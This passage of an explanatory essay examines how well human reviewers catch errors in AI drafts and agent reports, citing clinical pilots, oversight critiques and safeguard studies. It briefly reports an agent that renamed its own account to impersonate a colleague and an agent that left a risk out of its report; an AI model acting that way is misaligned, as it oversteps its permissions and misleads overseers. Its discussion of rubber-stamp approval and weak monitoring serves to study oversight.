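*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several pilots in live clinics where clinicians were free to ignore drafts written by GPT-4. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing.

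These clinicians seem more careful than the physicians in Biro's experiment, where at least 35% sent each faulty draft unedited. But the pilots measured use, editing and time, not how many errors clinicians caught. A clinician may discard a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, which removes any errors in it even if the clinician didn't notice them.

Suppose 22% of drafts contain an error, as in Biro's experiment, and clinicians use a fifth of the drafts and correct a third of the errors in the ones they use. About 3% of all replies would then contain an error from the AI, compared with 15% if clinicians used every draft. This assumes that clinicians discard faulty and sound drafts equally often, and it ignores errors in the replies they write themselves. If drafts improve and clinicians use more of them, catching the remaining errors will depend more on someone noticing them.

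Checking also takes some of the time a draft is supposed to save. In one pilot in Hu's review, clinicians with AI drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long to reply as before and sent longer replies. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

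The largest study of this kind compared AI drafts with the replies physicians had written. It covers 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at Dartmouth Health, a rural US health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, or failed to ask follow-up questions. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply from scratch. They inferred this from how much the drafts would need to change, and left measuring actual editing time to future work.

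Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author of the study, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. Adapting the AI to individual physicians' style reduced editing by 26%. Until drafts need little editing, busy physicians have a reason to ignore or skim them, and the AI's errors get through only when they skim.

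### The case against relying on oversight

Some critics argue that requiring people to oversee AI can do harm by making a faulty system look safe. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight that such policies assign them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without correcting them, because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the official who can overrule it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that people can oversee it, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

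The experiments with physicians, programmers and consultants support Green's first claim, at least for subtle errors. His claim about legitimacy depends more on how institutions behave. An employer would not be giving false assurance if it knew and published that its reviewers caught a third of the errors. The risk of false assurance comes from rules like Article 14, which an organisation might satisfy without measuring how well its reviewers catch errors.

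Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

It is fairer to blame some final readers than others. The lawyers in *Mata* deserved blame because they could have looked up the cases before they filed the brief, and they defended the invented cases after the court challenged them. A developer is much less able to catch a risk that an agent left out of its report, as in the Django example. The adviser is in between, because the lease was in her file but nothing in the memo gave her a reason to open it.

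Agents make the problem worse because they can act before anyone reads their reports. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, the authors list what effective oversight of an agent requires:

- knowledge of what the system can and can't do
- enough observation of its actions
- meaningful control over its behaviour
- intervention in time to prevent serious damage

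A reader who sees only a final report may have none of these. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share the responsibility, since individual users can't create these conditions alone. For example, the adviser can't make her agent record which documents it opened, however carefully she reads its report.

An approval step may also make an agent look less independent than it is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person approves everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy allows.

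### What readers contribute

Final readers can still be useful, even given the critics' evidence. Catching 40% of errors reduces harm, provided that the organisation doesn't use the reader as an excuse to deploy a worse system. Readers also contribute knowledge that the model lacks or fails to use. In one of the Dartmouth conversations, a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. Her physician replaced this unwarranted assumption, of a kind that a fluent draft can hide, with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

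A final reader can also give the client or patient someone to hold to account. The tenant can ask the adviser why she sent the memo, complain to her employer or sue. But this doesn't depend on assuming that she catches most errors. Her employer could accept liability for faulty memos even when she had checked them properly, much as Deloitte, rather than an individual consultant, gave the refund. The employer would then have a financial reason to find out how well its reviewers catch errors.

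### Reviewing selected cases

Organisations can ask less of readers by giving them fewer cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A rule then either accepted the verdict automatically or sent it to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest rule that met a reliability target and tested it on cases they had held back.

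| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases that needed human review to reach 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.4 would send clinicians 96 more cases in every 1,000 than Sonnet 5, a difference that a buyer would miss by comparing only the models' nearly equal accuracy scores. This is probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that organisations can measure how much work oversight takes.

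Both shares are surprisingly high. If clinicians corrected every wrong verdict they saw, reviewing a random 12% or 13% of cases would raise average accuracy to 76%. Part of the gap is probably due to the safety margin needed because the held-back cases must support the target statistically. The target is also modest, since it allows nearly one case in four to be wrong.

Stricter rules for accepting AI answers without human review can leave far fewer errors among them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested a system that scored its answers to difficult questions and could revise them for up to ten rounds. When it accepted answers that scored at least 0.90 in the first round, it handled 31.71% of the questions without a person, and 13.46% of the accepted answers were wrong. A second round raised the share it handled to 62.87%, with an error rate of 14.44%. When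 it required a perfect score, the error rate across ten rounds was 1.48%. If there was too little evidence that any rule met the organisation's standard, the method sent every question to a person.

Selection helps most if the reader spends the saved time on the remaining cases. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 memos into 700 that look safe, of which 2% are wrong, and 300 that look doubtful, of which 30% are wrong. A reader who checks all 1,000 and catches 40% of the errors leaves about 62 faulty memos. If she spends the same total time on only the 300 doubtful ones, she has more than three times as long for each. Under the exponential search formula that Lijo uses, she would catch about 82% of their errors, leaving about 16. The 14 faulty memos among the 700 she skips would bring the total to about 30, roughly half as many as before.

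That calculation assumes that extra time keeps exposing errors and the model sorts the memos well. If the model treats commercial leases as confidently as residential ones, the adviser will never see the memo about the shop. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the memos the model marks as safe.

### Automatic checks and limits on actions

Some checks don't need a person's attention. Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, provides free tools that compare citations with real court records. Fatigue doesn't affect these tools, so they can check every filing for invented cases. Lawyers still have to read the real cases, but they no longer have to confirm that the cases exist.

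Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by AI agents, mostly on research questions, and asked which safeguards could have detected the original error and acted on it. More than one safeguard could apply to a run.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent AI judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
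| Checking the agent's beliefs against its environment before it acts | 43% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Human review was never the most direct safeguard. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it, and people would have had to read long records to find it. These percentages are only estimates, because Claude judged the runs from their records and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Even so, in a survey of 86 deployed agent systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

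Extra checks add little if they all rely on the same evidence. Wang's team also cites a study of AI systems that approve payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the systems' votes blocked 7.4%. Similarly, a colleague who reads only the lease memo would be a weaker second check than one who reads the lease.

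Limits on what an agent can do matter most when nobody can undo the result. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back. For this reason, a system called Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked them together. The adviser's agent could likewise prepare the notice but hold the email until she had confirmed the type of lease. She would then have one specific thing to check while she could still prevent the harm.

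### Measuring the reviewers

A lack of complaints or a high number of approvals doesn't show an organisation that review works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, with the system set to block the action if a reviewer approves one. Approval times can reveal that someone is barely reading, but they don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

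A firm can't measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely with only a few seeded errors. If she catches 20 out of 50, her true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%. The firm could combine several reviewers' results to get a more precise average, but it would then learn little about any one of them. It would need to seed unwarranted assumptions as well as wrong figures, because doing well on one kind of error is weak evidence of doing well on the other.

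Audits of finished work have a related problem, since auditors miss errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if nobody knows how reliable the human checkers are, one judgement per output generally can't establish how accurate the outputs are. Suppose an auditor objects to 8.5% of all memos, and her false alarms affect 5% of the sound ones. The true error rate then depends on her catch rate:

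| Auditor's catch rate | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 4.7% |

Having a second person judge each memo, or an expert settle disagreements, would narrow the possibilities but cost more. Agreement between auditors can also be misleading when they approve nearly everything. When pairs of people reviewed the simulated office tasks that Barres and colleagues built, the other reviewer agreed with 92.1% of judgements that a situation was realistic but only 30.0% of judgements that it was unrealistic.

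### When final review is realistic

A reader's catch rate is high enough if the escape rate is one that the organisation can accept. From the earlier formula, the share of errors she has to catch and correct is at least

1 − (acceptable escape rate / model's error rate).

If the adviser's firm accepts errors in 1% of finished memos and the model gets 10% wrong, she must correct 90% of the errors. In the experiments on substantive errors, people reading alone rarely came close to that. If the model gets only 1.5% wrong, she must correct only a third of them, which is realistic as long as she doesn't become less careful because errors are rare.

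Whether she can reach the required rate depends on her working conditions as well as her diligence. She needs:

- the source material, such as the lease, and enough knowledge to recognise an error in it
- time to check, which her employer counts as part of her work
- the authority to reject a draft, and a chance to do so before it takes effect
- recent results on seeded errors of the kinds that matter in her work

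Checking that citations exist can easily meet these conditions, and software can do most of the checking. Reviewing replies to patients can meet them if the physician has the patient's record open and few enough messages to think about each one. Reviewing an agent's report at the end of a long task usually can't, because the reader hasn't seen most of the work and some of its effects may be permanent.

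If an organisation can't provide these conditions, it should narrow what the AI does or add safeguards that don't depend on the reader. The adviser's firm could, for example, restrict the model to residential leases and require staff to enter the type of lease into the software before they request a memo. The adviser would still read each draft and be responsible for it, but the tenant's money would no longer depend on her noticing what the memo left out.
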